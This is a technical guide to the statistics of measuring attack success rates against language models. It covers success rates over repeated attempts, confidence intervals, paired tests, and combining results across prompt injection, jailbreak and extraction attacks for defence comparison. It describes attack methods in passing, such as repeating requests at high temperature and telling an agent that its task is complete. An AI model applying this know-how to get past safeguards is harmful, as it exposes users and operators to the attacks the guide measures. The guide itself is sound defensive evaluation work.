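For example, suppose a test has two requests with success chances of 40% and 0% per attempt. The average is 20%, and 49 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once on the first request and never on the second, so ASR@49 is 50%. If a higher temperature changes the chances to 38% and 2%, the average is still 20%. But 49 attempts now have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once on the second request, so ASR@49 rises to about 81%.

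Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone as an attack. They sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks, unaltered and at a temperature of 2.0, and sampled 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' study, which allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

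The 83% and 88% figures came from different judges, so they aren't directly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were also harmless, which makes 83% a poor estimate of how often repetition extracts dangerous material. The result is still a strong reason to include an arm that repeats each request without any attack, using the same number of attempts. A jailbreak that doesn't beat that arm adds nothing beyond the effect of repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a tougher comparison, since it randomly changes the wording each time.

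### When some goals are more vulnerable than others

The attack success rate for one attempt (ASR@1) can't predict the rate for 100 attempts (ASR@100) on its own, because it doesn't show how vulnerability varies between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models that variation with a method called SABER.

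SABER assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ, and that attempts are independent. It models how θ varies across goals with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The average θ is α ÷ (α + β), which equals ASR@1. When α is small, most goals have a θ very close to zero and a few are easy.

The number of successes in n attempts at a goal then follows a Beta-binomial distribution. The chance that all N attempts at a randomly chosen goal fail is a product of N fractions, so

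ASR@N = 1 − [β ÷ (α + β)] × [(β + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1) ÷ (α + β + N − 1)]

Each fraction is closer to 1 than the one before. After a run of failures, the goals that remain are mostly the hard ones, so another attempt achieves less. For large N, the formula is close to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − A × N^(−α)

where A is a constant that depends on α and β. This is SABER's scaling law. It implies that ten times as many attempts multiply the share of unachieved goals by 10^(−α). If α is 1, only a tenth of those goals remain. If α is 0.1, 79% of them do.

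Suppose attackers beat each of two systems 4% of the time with one attempt. In the first system, an attempt at any goal has a 4% chance of success. In the second, the chance varies between goals, following a Beta(0.1, 2.4) distribution, which also averages 4%.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal equally vulnerable | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| Vulnerability follows Beta(0.1, 2.4) | 4% | 17% | 33% |

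An operator who knew only the 4% figure could not tell these systems apart, although a persistent attacker would achieve nearly all of their goals against one system and a third of them against the other.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

To use the model, evaluators make n attempts at each goal and find the α and β that best explain the number of successes per goal. They can then anchor the curve to the success rate they measured:

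predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

If ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.3, the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 for each of the 12 combinations and compared it with the measured value. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, while SABER allows for a chance of success too small to show up in 100 attempts.

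The worst of the 12 predictions was about 6 points too low. The predictions also remained accurate with fewer requests. The average error was 2.1 points with 80 of the 159 requests and 2.9 points with 40.

Attack rankings changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalisation succeeded less often on the first attempt (ASR@1) than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but had a higher success rate by the fifteenth attempt.

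SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For a 95% success rate, its three published predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223, respectively. The predictions are close enough to judge whether limiting repeated requests would help.

The predictions apply only to the combination of goals, attack, model and judge that produced the data. They also assume that attempts are independent, so they don't describe an attacker who learns from each failure. And the scaling law approaches 100% for any α above zero, which would be wrong for a defence that makes some goals impossible, such as software that never lets an agent send money, however many requests an attacker makes.

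### Success by number of attempts on Claude models

The attack success rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% at one, ten and a hundred attempts) date from 2025. Narisetty and colleagues describe them as results for coding environments, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark of attacks on tool use by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card reports a separate coding test in which the model used extended thinking and an adaptive attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

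If every goal had been equally vulnerable, a 4.7% rate would have grown to 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The measured rate was fairly close to this at ten attempts but far below it at a hundred. A Beta distribution that matches the rates at one and ten attempts also predicts too high a rate at a hundred, about 85%. Some goals may have resisted nearly every attack, or the attempts may not have been independent, since Gray Swan drew them from a pool of known attacks that may resemble one another. Either way, extrapolating from ten attempts would have overstated the risk at a hundred.

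Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the most secure reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

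The fall from 33.6% to 0.7% at ten attempts doesn't measure progress, because the benchmarks contain different attacks. Gray Swan's contestants wrote the newer attacks against other models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in those contests usually do worse, and it leaves those models out of its results. A safety classifier also sent 23% of Fable 5.1's test runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, as it would for real users.

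Other tests in the same card allowed 200 attempts per scenario and show that some scenarios can be much more vulnerable than others. When Fable 5 operated a computer through its screen, 2.50% of attempts succeeded, and attackers broke six of the 14 scenarios. If all 14 had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken every one.

A safeguard's benefit can also shrink as attempts accumulate. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 2% for every goal, a relative reduction of 80%. After 100 independent attempts, attackers achieve almost 100% of goals without the filter and 87% with it, a relative reduction of only 13%. In the 2025 computer-use test, safeguards lowered the one-attempt attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%. At 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9%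 with them. Evaluators should report results with and without the safeguard at several attempt counts, including the largest that the threat model allows.

### How precise a rate from 100 goals is

The office assistant's team recorded 4 successful injections in 100 goals. Another 100 goals of the same kind might have given 2 successes, or 8. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method for calculating a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of tests.

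The textbook interval for a percentage works poorly when successes are rare, and with no successes at all it runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Dinu and Zeba use for attack success rates, behaves better:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of goals and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 4 successes in 100, the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%.

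The developers had claimed that attackers would achieve at most 5% of goals. The observed 4% is consistent with that claim, but also with a true rate of 9%, which would contradict it. With 100 goals, the whole interval would fall below 5% only if attackers achieved none of them. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the team would need about 1,800 goals to bring the whole interval below that limit. A team that wants to demonstrate a limit should do this calculation before writing its goals, because the largest test it can run may be too small to support the claim.

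### When no attack succeeds

If an attack succeeds on none of 100 goals, its true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a true rate of 3%, a test of 100 goals would find no successes about 5% of the time.

The general shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of goals. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 goals with no successes, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. (The Wilson formula gives 3.7% for zero in 100. It is higher mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the error at each end.)

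Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 had 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. Dividing 3 by 110 gives an upper limit of 2.7% for the share of similar scenarios that ten attempts would break. Dividing by all 1,100 attempts would give 0.3%, but that treats ten attempts at the same scenario as ten different scenarios.

Differences between very low attack success rates are hard to establish. In the computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic says this difference can't be distinguished from noise. If the models were equally secure, seven successes would split 5 to 2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time.

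### Comparing the two arms goal by goal

The office assistant's filter cut successful jailbreaks from 20 to 10 out of 100 goals. An unpaired test, which treats the results with and without the filter as separate samples, gives a p-value of about 0.05. That is the probability of a difference at least this large if the filter had no effect.

But both arms used the same goals, and comparing them goal by goal uses that information. Suppose the results were:

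| | Achieved with the filter | Blocked with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved without the filter | 8 | 12 |
| Blocked without the filter | 2 | 78 |

The 86 goals with the same result in both arms don't help to decide which arm is more secure, so the test uses only the other 14. In 12 of these, the attack worked only without the filter, and in 2 it worked only with the filter. If the filter made no difference, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴, or about 0.013. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

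The paired test gives stronger evidence here because many goals had the same outcome in both arms. If no goal had succeeded in both, 20 goals would have changed in one direction and 10 in the other, and the p-value would have been about 0.10. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the totals can't run the test. Evaluators should publish the number of goals that changed in each direction, or the result for every goal.

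Because a p-value doesn't show how much the filter helps, the team can report the reduction of 10 percentage points with its interval, about 3 to 17 points when calculated from the paired results. A customer may well decide that a 17-point reduction would justify the filter's cost but a 3-point reduction wouldn't.

The two attacks that worked only with the filter on may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Similarly, in Anthropic's coding test of Claude Sonnet 5 without extended thinking, attackers succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios, and in 7 of 40 after Anthropic added a detector for injections. Chance is a much more likely explanation for the increase than the detector helping the attackers.

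### Goals and attempts that resemble one another

The Wilson interval and the paired test assume that each goal provides independent evidence. Suppose the office assistant's team had built its 100 injection goals from 20 email templates, changing only the names and amounts to get five goals from each. A filter that recognises a template will probably stop all five versions, so the results would provide less evidence than results from 100 unrelated goals.

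A standard correction estimates how many independent goals the sample is worth:

effective number of goals = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of goals per template, and ρ measures how similar results are within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.5, the 100 goals give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval around 4% widens from 1.6%–9.8% to 0.9%–16.6%.

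A cluster bootstrap avoids estimating ρ. A program draws 20 templates at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the goals that belong to each. It calculates the attack success rate, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Dinu and Zeba resample whole test cases this way. The method becomes unreliable with few templates, and it can't help when there are no successes, because every resample will also contain none.

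Repeated attempts at one goal also form a cluster, and ignoring this can make a small test look much more precise than it is. In the computer-use test of Fable 5, 70 of 2,800 attempts succeeded. Treating those attempts as independent gives an interval from 2.0% to 3.1%. But the test had only 14 scenarios, of which 6 were broken, and the interval for that share is 21% to 67%. More attempts at the same scenarios would give better estimates for those scenarios, but wouldn't show what would happen in others.

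For the same reason, rerunning an entire test can't replace adding more goals. Narisetty and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, which reduces the noise from the model's random choices but doesn't correct for any peculiarity of the tasks. Reruns do help measure that noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) repeated four jailbreak attacks with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The attack success rate usually varied by no more than 20 percentage points between seeds. In one setup it varied by 50 points, partly because the test had only ten prompts, so each prompt counted for ten points.

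Some of the noise can come from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. The rates did not fall when the judge's temperature was set to zero, because the judge then gave the same verdict every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would also reject real successes that the judge misses once. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the noise without changing the criterion.

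### Making many comparisons

If a useless filter goes through 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it works, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will make it look effective. A developer who tries many attack types, models and settings and then reports the best result may be reporting a result that is due to chance.

The simplest protection is to name the main comparison before testing begins and label everything else exploratory. If several comparisons matter equally, evaluators can divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The office assistant's team made three, so each needs a p-value below 0.017. The jailbreak result passes with 0.013, but it wouldn't have passed with the unpaired test.

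Choosing between versions of a defence causes a similar problem, even when no p-values are involved. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a filter, all with a true attack success rate of 10%, on separate sets of 100 goals. The lowest measured rate will be about 6% on average, purely by luck. The team should retest the version it picks on held-out goals and report that second result.

### What an interval leaves out

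A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from testing a limited number of goals. It applies only if future goals resemble the tested ones and attackers use the same methods. A better attack can have a true success rate far outside the interval.

In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker broke 27 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. The 95% interval for the share of scenarios broken is 52% to 80%. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts each, it broke all 40, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, because Gray Swan had trained it on the test scenarios. But the weaker attacker was trained on them too, so that advantage doesn't explain the difference between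 the two.

Intervals don't cover mistakes in the setup either. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had run with thinking switched on, because the default setting had changed. Repeating those tests would have narrowed the intervals, but the results would still have been for the wrong configuration. The intervals here also don't include the judge's errors. If evaluators correct a rate for those errors, they need to widen the interval to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

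## Combining results across attack types

The office assistant's evaluators have separate attack success rates (ASRs) for prompt injection, jailbreaks and data extraction. Readers often want a single figure, especially when choosing between defences. Evaluators can combine the three rates in several ways, each corresponding to a different kind of attacker.

### Four ways to combine the results

The plain mean is the sum of the rates divided by the number of attack types. For the office assistant, it falls from 20.7% without the filter to 5.3% with it. These are the success rates of an attacker who picks an attack type at random.

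A weighted mean gives more importance to some types than to others:

weighted mean = w₁ × ASR₁ + w₂ × ASR₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

A weighted average of the success rates for each attack type gives the overall success rate if each weight is that type's share of real attacks. The average stops being accurate when attackers respond to the defence by switching to other types.

The worst case is the highest rate for any one attack type. It applies to an attacker who knows which type works best and can use it. For the office assistant, it falls from 40% to 10%. The worst type also changes from injection to jailbreaks, so a report should name the type along with the rate.

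The union is the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, and it describes an attacker who tries everything. Evaluators can count it directly when all the attacks pursue the same goals, as they do when several methods of injection share one list. The assistant's three attack types have different goals, so the nearest equivalent is the chance that an attacker who tries each type once succeeds at least once. If the outcomes are independent, this is

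1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.02) = 15.3%

Without the filter, it is 53.0%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a skilled attacker probably does better at all three types. If the successes overlapped as much as possible, the figure with the filter would be 10%, and if they never overlapped it would be 16%.

The mean can't exceed the worst case, which can't exceed the union. A developer who quotes an "overall ASR" for this filter without explaining the calculation could mean 5.3%, 10% or 15.3%.

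### Worst cases in image-classifier research

Training an image classifier to resist one kind of alteration, such as faint noise, can leave it vulnerable to another, such as a small rotation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore defined two measures for a classifier that faces several kinds of alteration. One is the average of the error rates for each kind. The other, the union, is the error rate when the attacker picks the most damaging kind for each image. They consider the average useful for studying trade-offs, but prefer the union as a measure of security.

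If noise fools a classifier on four of ten images and rotation fools it on three others, the mean error rate for the two attacks is 35%. The error rate under the stronger attack is 40%, and the union, which counts every image that either attack fools, is 70%.

Even the union can understate what a creative attacker can do. Tramèr and Boneh showed that a little noise combined with a small rotation can fool a classifier that resists each one alone. An attacker might similarly combine two types of attack on the office assistant by using a jailbreak's persuasive wording in a malicious email. Testing each type separately would miss this combined attack.

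*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applies the union to different methods of making the same kind of alteration. Its tool, AutoAttack, runs four methods and counts an image as a failure if any of them fools the classifier. This mattered for one published classifier, which labelled 79.3% of images correctly without an attack and, according to its developers, 52.4% under attack.

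| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | 40.0% |
| APGD with a different loss | 32.3% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% |
| Mean of the four | 43.0% |
| AutoAttack (union) | 18.5% |

FAB had no effect on this classifier, but including it raises the mean accuracy from 30.9% to 43.0%, which makes the classifier look more secure. Including FAB doesn't change the union.

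Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 classifiers, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. It can't replace attacks designed for a particular defence, because Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard lists each classifier's AutoAttack accuracy beside the best known accuracy, so readers can see whether another attack has done better.

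A defence's average performance across attacks can be much better than its performance against the worst one. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The classifiers did reasonably well on average, but each did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst.

### Choosing between two defences

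Suppose the office assistant's developers are also considering a rival to their filter:

| | No defence | Filter | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Data extraction | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Plain mean | 20.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Worst type | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| One attempt at each type, if independent | 53.0% | 15.3% | 14.0% |

The rival has a better mean than the filter, but its worst case is worse. The rival also does slightly better against an attacker who tries each attack type once, although the filter would do better if the successful attacks on it overlapped heavily.

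The choice should depend on who the attackers are and how much harm they could do. An outsider who can only send emails or share files succeeds 4% of the time against the filter and 0% of the time against the rival. A malicious user who tries one jailbreak and one extraction succeeds 11.8% of the time against the filter, assuming the two attempts are independent, and 14% of the time against the rival. A company whose only users are trusted employees should prefer the rival, while a public service may be better off with the filter.

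Developers who face both kinds of attacker can estimate the total damage. Suppose they expect 40 injections, 100 jailbreak attempts and 10 extraction attempts a year. The filter would let through 11.8 attacks (1.6 + 10 + 0.2), and the rival 14. But if each successful injection or extraction costs $10,000 and each successful jailbreak costs $500, the expected loss is $23,000 with the filter and $7,000 with the rival.

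The cost estimates will be rough, so it helps to calculate the cost ratio at which the answer changes. With these frequencies, the rival leads to less damage whenever a successful injection or extraction costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a successful jailbreak. The developers may be confident that the ratio is higher than this even if they can't estimate either cost.

They could also set a separate limit for each attack type instead of combining the results, as Dai and colleagues do in their framework. With limits of 5% for injection, 12% for jailbreaks and 3% for extraction, the filter would pass on its measured rates and the rival would fail.

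All these comparisons treat the measured rates as exact. The two means come from 16 and 14 successes in 300 attempts. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the developers may need to test more goals before choosing.

### Averages in recent studies

Averaging over attacks is common in research on jailbreaks. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared defences by the average share of harmful prompts that a model resisted across seven jailbreaks. On the model Gemma-2, a defence called Surgical had a higher average (79.0%) than one called InferAligner (70.7%), but a lower worst-case result. Both did worst against requests written in cipher, where Surgical resisted 14% and InferAligner 24%.

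An average can also rise while a model becomes more vulnerable to some attacks. Dang and colleagues' defence, TERM, raised Qwen3-14B's average resistance across seven jailbreaks from 72.7% to 79.1%. Most of the gain came from one jailbreak, AIM, for which resistance rose from 55% to 87%. Resistance to three of the other six fell by 3 to 6 percentage points.

The same problem occurs with prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested five static attacks on an agent that used the small model Qwen3-4B. PromptGuard, a filter, had an average ASR of 10.3%, compared with 17.1% for Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after any outside text. PromptGuard stopped almost every attempt in three of the attacks, but another succeeded 31.2% of the time, while the most successful attack against Sandwiching succeeded 25.5% of the time.

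Both studies publish the result for each attack, so readers can find the worst case, which they couldn't do from the average alone. For example, the 3.3% average that Yin and colleagues report for DoubtProbe includes a benchmark on which 10.0% of jailbreaks still succeeded.

### When many attacks are the same attack

Some evaluators pool all their attack prompts and divide the number of successes by the total number of prompts. This weights each type of attack by its share of the prompts, which may depend only on how easy those prompts were to produce.

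Suppose a test contains 1,000 injections, of which 900 use one technique with different wording and 100 are split evenly among ten other techniques. A filter that blocks all 900 and half of the rest has a pooled ASR of 5%, but its ASR averaged over the 11 techniques is 45%. A filter that blocks the other 100 and none of the 900 has a pooled ASR of 90%, but its average over the techniques is 9%.

Automated attack tools can easily produce collections like this. In a November 2026 study, He and colleagues ran two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain a copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies with three unfamiliar methods. The most successful method had an ASR of 47.5%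 against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could meet a requirement for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

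To check for repetition, the researchers used a language model to describe how each injection worked. They built a dictionary of strategies from those descriptions and measured how well it explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. A third tool, rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60. It also collected the most injections, 8,299, and training on them cut the highest ASR to 20.0%. A large collection can therefore be useful if it is varied.

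The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 of only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked on them. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, and in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. The collections differed in size and sampling as well as variety.

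The experiment concerned training data, but repetition affects tests too. Deleting identical prompts doesn't solve the problem, because reworded copies remain. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged 20 public datasets of prompt injections and still had 444,498 attack instructions after removing exact duplicates. It proposes classifying injections by how the text is built, for example whether it imitates a system message or disguises the instruction, rather than by topic or wording. It found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only part of the range of these techniques, and that people in an attack contest favoured methods that are underrepresented in those benchmarks.

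Evaluators should group their attacks by technique, report how many techniques they tried, and give the ASR for each. Damianakis and Psounis found that most injections combine several techniques, so grouping them takes some judgement. Software can help, but in their study its agreement with their classification was only about halfway between chance and perfect, so people should check its groupings. The union is less sensitive to repetition because it counts each goal once, however many times attacks achieve it.

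### Missing results and unlike units

If the team never tested the rival against extraction, it might leave that type out and report a mean of 7%, or enter a zero and report 4.7%. The true mean across all three types could be from 4.7% to 38%, because the extraction rate could be from 0% to 100%. The team should leave the cell blank, explain why, and compare the defences only on attack types that both were tested against. The filter and the rival would then tie, with a mean of 7% each over injection and jailbreaks.

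For the worst case and the union, leaving out an attack can only make a defence look more secure. A defence tested against three attack types therefore has an unfair advantage over one tested against six.

Cells are also missing when defences exist only for particular models. He et al. tested Meta-SecAlign on a small Llama model and SecOPD on a larger Qwen model, using a genetic search, which evolves new attacks from earlier ones. Meta-SecAlign reduced the search's ASR on the Llama model from 17.5% to 12.5%, while SecOPD reduced it on the Qwen model from 70.0% to 30.0%. SecOPD therefore prevented far more attacks, even though its final ASR was higher. The researchers sensibly compared each defence only with others on the same model.

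Because the metrics for different attack types often don't share a scale, averaging a jailbreak ASR with a classifier's accuracy produces a meaningless number. Dai and colleagues offer a partial solution for image attacks. They divide a classifier's accuracy by the best accuracy achievable against the same attack, which they estimate by training other models to resist it:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × accuracy under attack ÷ best achievable accuracy under that attack

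Expressing a classifier's accuracy against each attack as a percentage of the best achievable accuracy adjusts for some attacks being harder to resist than others. An accuracy of 40% scores 80 if the best achievable is 50%, but 50 if the best achievable is 80%. The score doesn't adjust for how harmful each attack is, and a better estimate of what is achievable would change every classifier's score.

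### How a single score can mislead

A developer can improve a mean without improving the defence. The rival's mean falls from 4.7% to 3.5% if its developer splits injection into separate rows for emails and shared files, since the rival stops both. The developer could also lower the mean by adding other attacks that the rival already stops, or by choosing the weights after seeing the results. The worst case is harder to manipulate in these ways, but a developer can still improve it by leaving out the most successful attack.

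Another problem is that a score combining security with usefulness can rise even when one of them gets worse. Dang and colleagues take the share of harmful prompts that a model resists and subtract the share of harmless requests that it refuses. With TERM, Gemma3-4B's score rose from 34.0 to 51.6, although the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 8.7% to 11.7%. They acknowledge that a higher score doesn't mean that both parts have improved.

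Subtracting one rate from the other treats a percentage point of each as equally important. Few operators would choose equal weights, because harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks.

A score also becomes less useful as results approach its maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness evaluations. Small differences near the top of such a test are weak evidence of which model is more secure.

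### Plotting security against usefulness

A scatter plot can show security and usefulness without merging them. Each defence is a point, with its worst-case ASR on the horizontal axis and the share of legitimate tasks completed on the vertical axis, so the best position is the top left. A defence is better on both measures than any other defence that lies below it and to its right. If one defence is more secure and another more useful, the choice between them depends on how much the operator values each quality.

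These results from He and colleagues, again for Qwen3-4B and five static attacks, provide the coordinates for two such plots:

| Defence | Mean ASR | Worst ASR | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 46.2% | 61.9% | 44.5% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 25.5% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 31.2% | 63.9% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 5.7% | 63.9% | 33.8% |
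| CaMeL | 1.7% | 2.9% | 57.7% | 37.1% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 1.4% | 65.0% | 57.9% |

PIGuard completes more tasks than CaMeL when there is no attack, but it is less secure. Under attack, CaMeL completes more tasks and is also more secure. Evaluators should therefore draw one plot for utility without an attack and another for utility under attack.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own defence, is better than all the others on both measures in both plots, but one of the five attacks succeeded more often against PIPETTE (6 of 420 attempts) than against CaMeL (4 of 420). The attacks were also static, and adaptive searches on other models protected by PIPETTE succeeded up to 10% of the time.

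The choice of security metric can matter as much as the choice of utility metric. Suppose the office assistant completes 152 of its 200 harmless tasks with the rival defence and 148 with the filter. The rival is better on both metrics if the horizontal axis shows the mean ASR, but neither defence is better on both if it shows the worst-case ASR.

### What to report first

The full table should come first, with one row for each attack type and the raw counts for every defence and the baseline. Readers can then apply their own weights and ignore attacks that don't concern them.

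The report should next give the worst-case result and name the attack type that produced it. This result tends to be slightly too high because it is the highest of several noisy measurements, so evaluators who need a precise figure can retest that attack type on new goals.

Any other summary should come last, together with its weights, the reasons for them and the date when the evaluators chose them. For the office assistant, the text below the table might read:

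> The filter is weakest against jailbreaks, which achieved 10 of 100 goals with the filter and 20 without it. An attacker who tries each attack type once would succeed about 15% of the time if the outcomes are independent, and between 10% and 16% of the time if they are not. Before the test, the operator forecast 40 injection, 100 jailbreak and 10 extraction attempts a year. If attacks occur in those proportions, 7.9% would succeed.

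## Documenting the security posture of the defended system

A table of attack success rates shows how a defended system did in a test. Anyone deciding whether to use the system also needs to know who maintains its defences, which attacks nobody tried, and what will happen when an attack succeeds. Security engineers call all of this the system's security posture.

NIST's glossary defines *security posture* as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, based on the people, hardware, software and policies that protect them and on the organisation's ability to "react as the situation changes". NIST cautions that the glossary's entries are not official or preferred definitions. The Australian government's cybersecurity site defines the term as the level of risk to which a system is exposed.

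Suppose two companies run the same assistant with the same filter, and both measure an attack success rate (ASR) of 4%. One has an on-call engineer who can stop outgoing messages within ten minutes, while nobody at the other reads the alerts. The first company has the stronger posture by either definition, despite the identical ASR.

### What to record

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| System and configuration | Dated model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, settings, test dates |
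| Claim and threat model | What the defence should prevent, against which attacker, and the tolerated failure rate |
| Defences and owners | Each defence, where it acts, and who may change it or switch it off |
| Coverage | Every attack type considered, including those omitted |
| Results | Raw counts with and without the defence, attack budgets, intervals, and the worst attack type |
| Judge | How the evaluators decided what succeeded, and the judge's error rates |
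| Costs to users | Tasks lost, harmless requests refused, delay |
| Known weaknesses | Attacks that worked, and whether anyone has fixed them |
| Untested attacks | Each omission and its reason |
| Residual risk | The damage still expected, and the person who accepted it |
| Response plan | Who acts on an alert, how fast, and what they can shut down |
| Retest triggers | Events that make the results out of date |

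The configuration field should record the model version and reasoning setting as well as the product name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, describes a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. The July version, also called GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed in use in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. The same document gives safety results at the models' lowest reasoning settings and capability results at the highest, so a reader who didn't know this could wrongly assume that both were measured at the same setting.

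When a score gets worse, the judge field helps readers find out why. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test. It investigated and found that some of the errors were the grader's, while the rest appeared to be a real decline. A posture report should give the number of errors in each group.

The amount of activity a safeguard blocks doesn't show how much it disrupts harmless users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. Without a false positive rate, readers can't tell how much of the increase is harmless work.

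The description of residual risk should include reasons that readers can challenge, because this field is the most open to wishful thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives such reasons for "dots", the company's always-on agents. After human testers found weaknesses, OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask for confirmation. It judged the remaining vulnerabilities acceptable because attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. A customer can compare these reasons with their own circumstances. For example, the need for permissive instructions gives little protection in an office where staff routinely tell an agent to handle everything, and an attack that is hard to reproduce can still succeed if the attacker sends thousands of emails.

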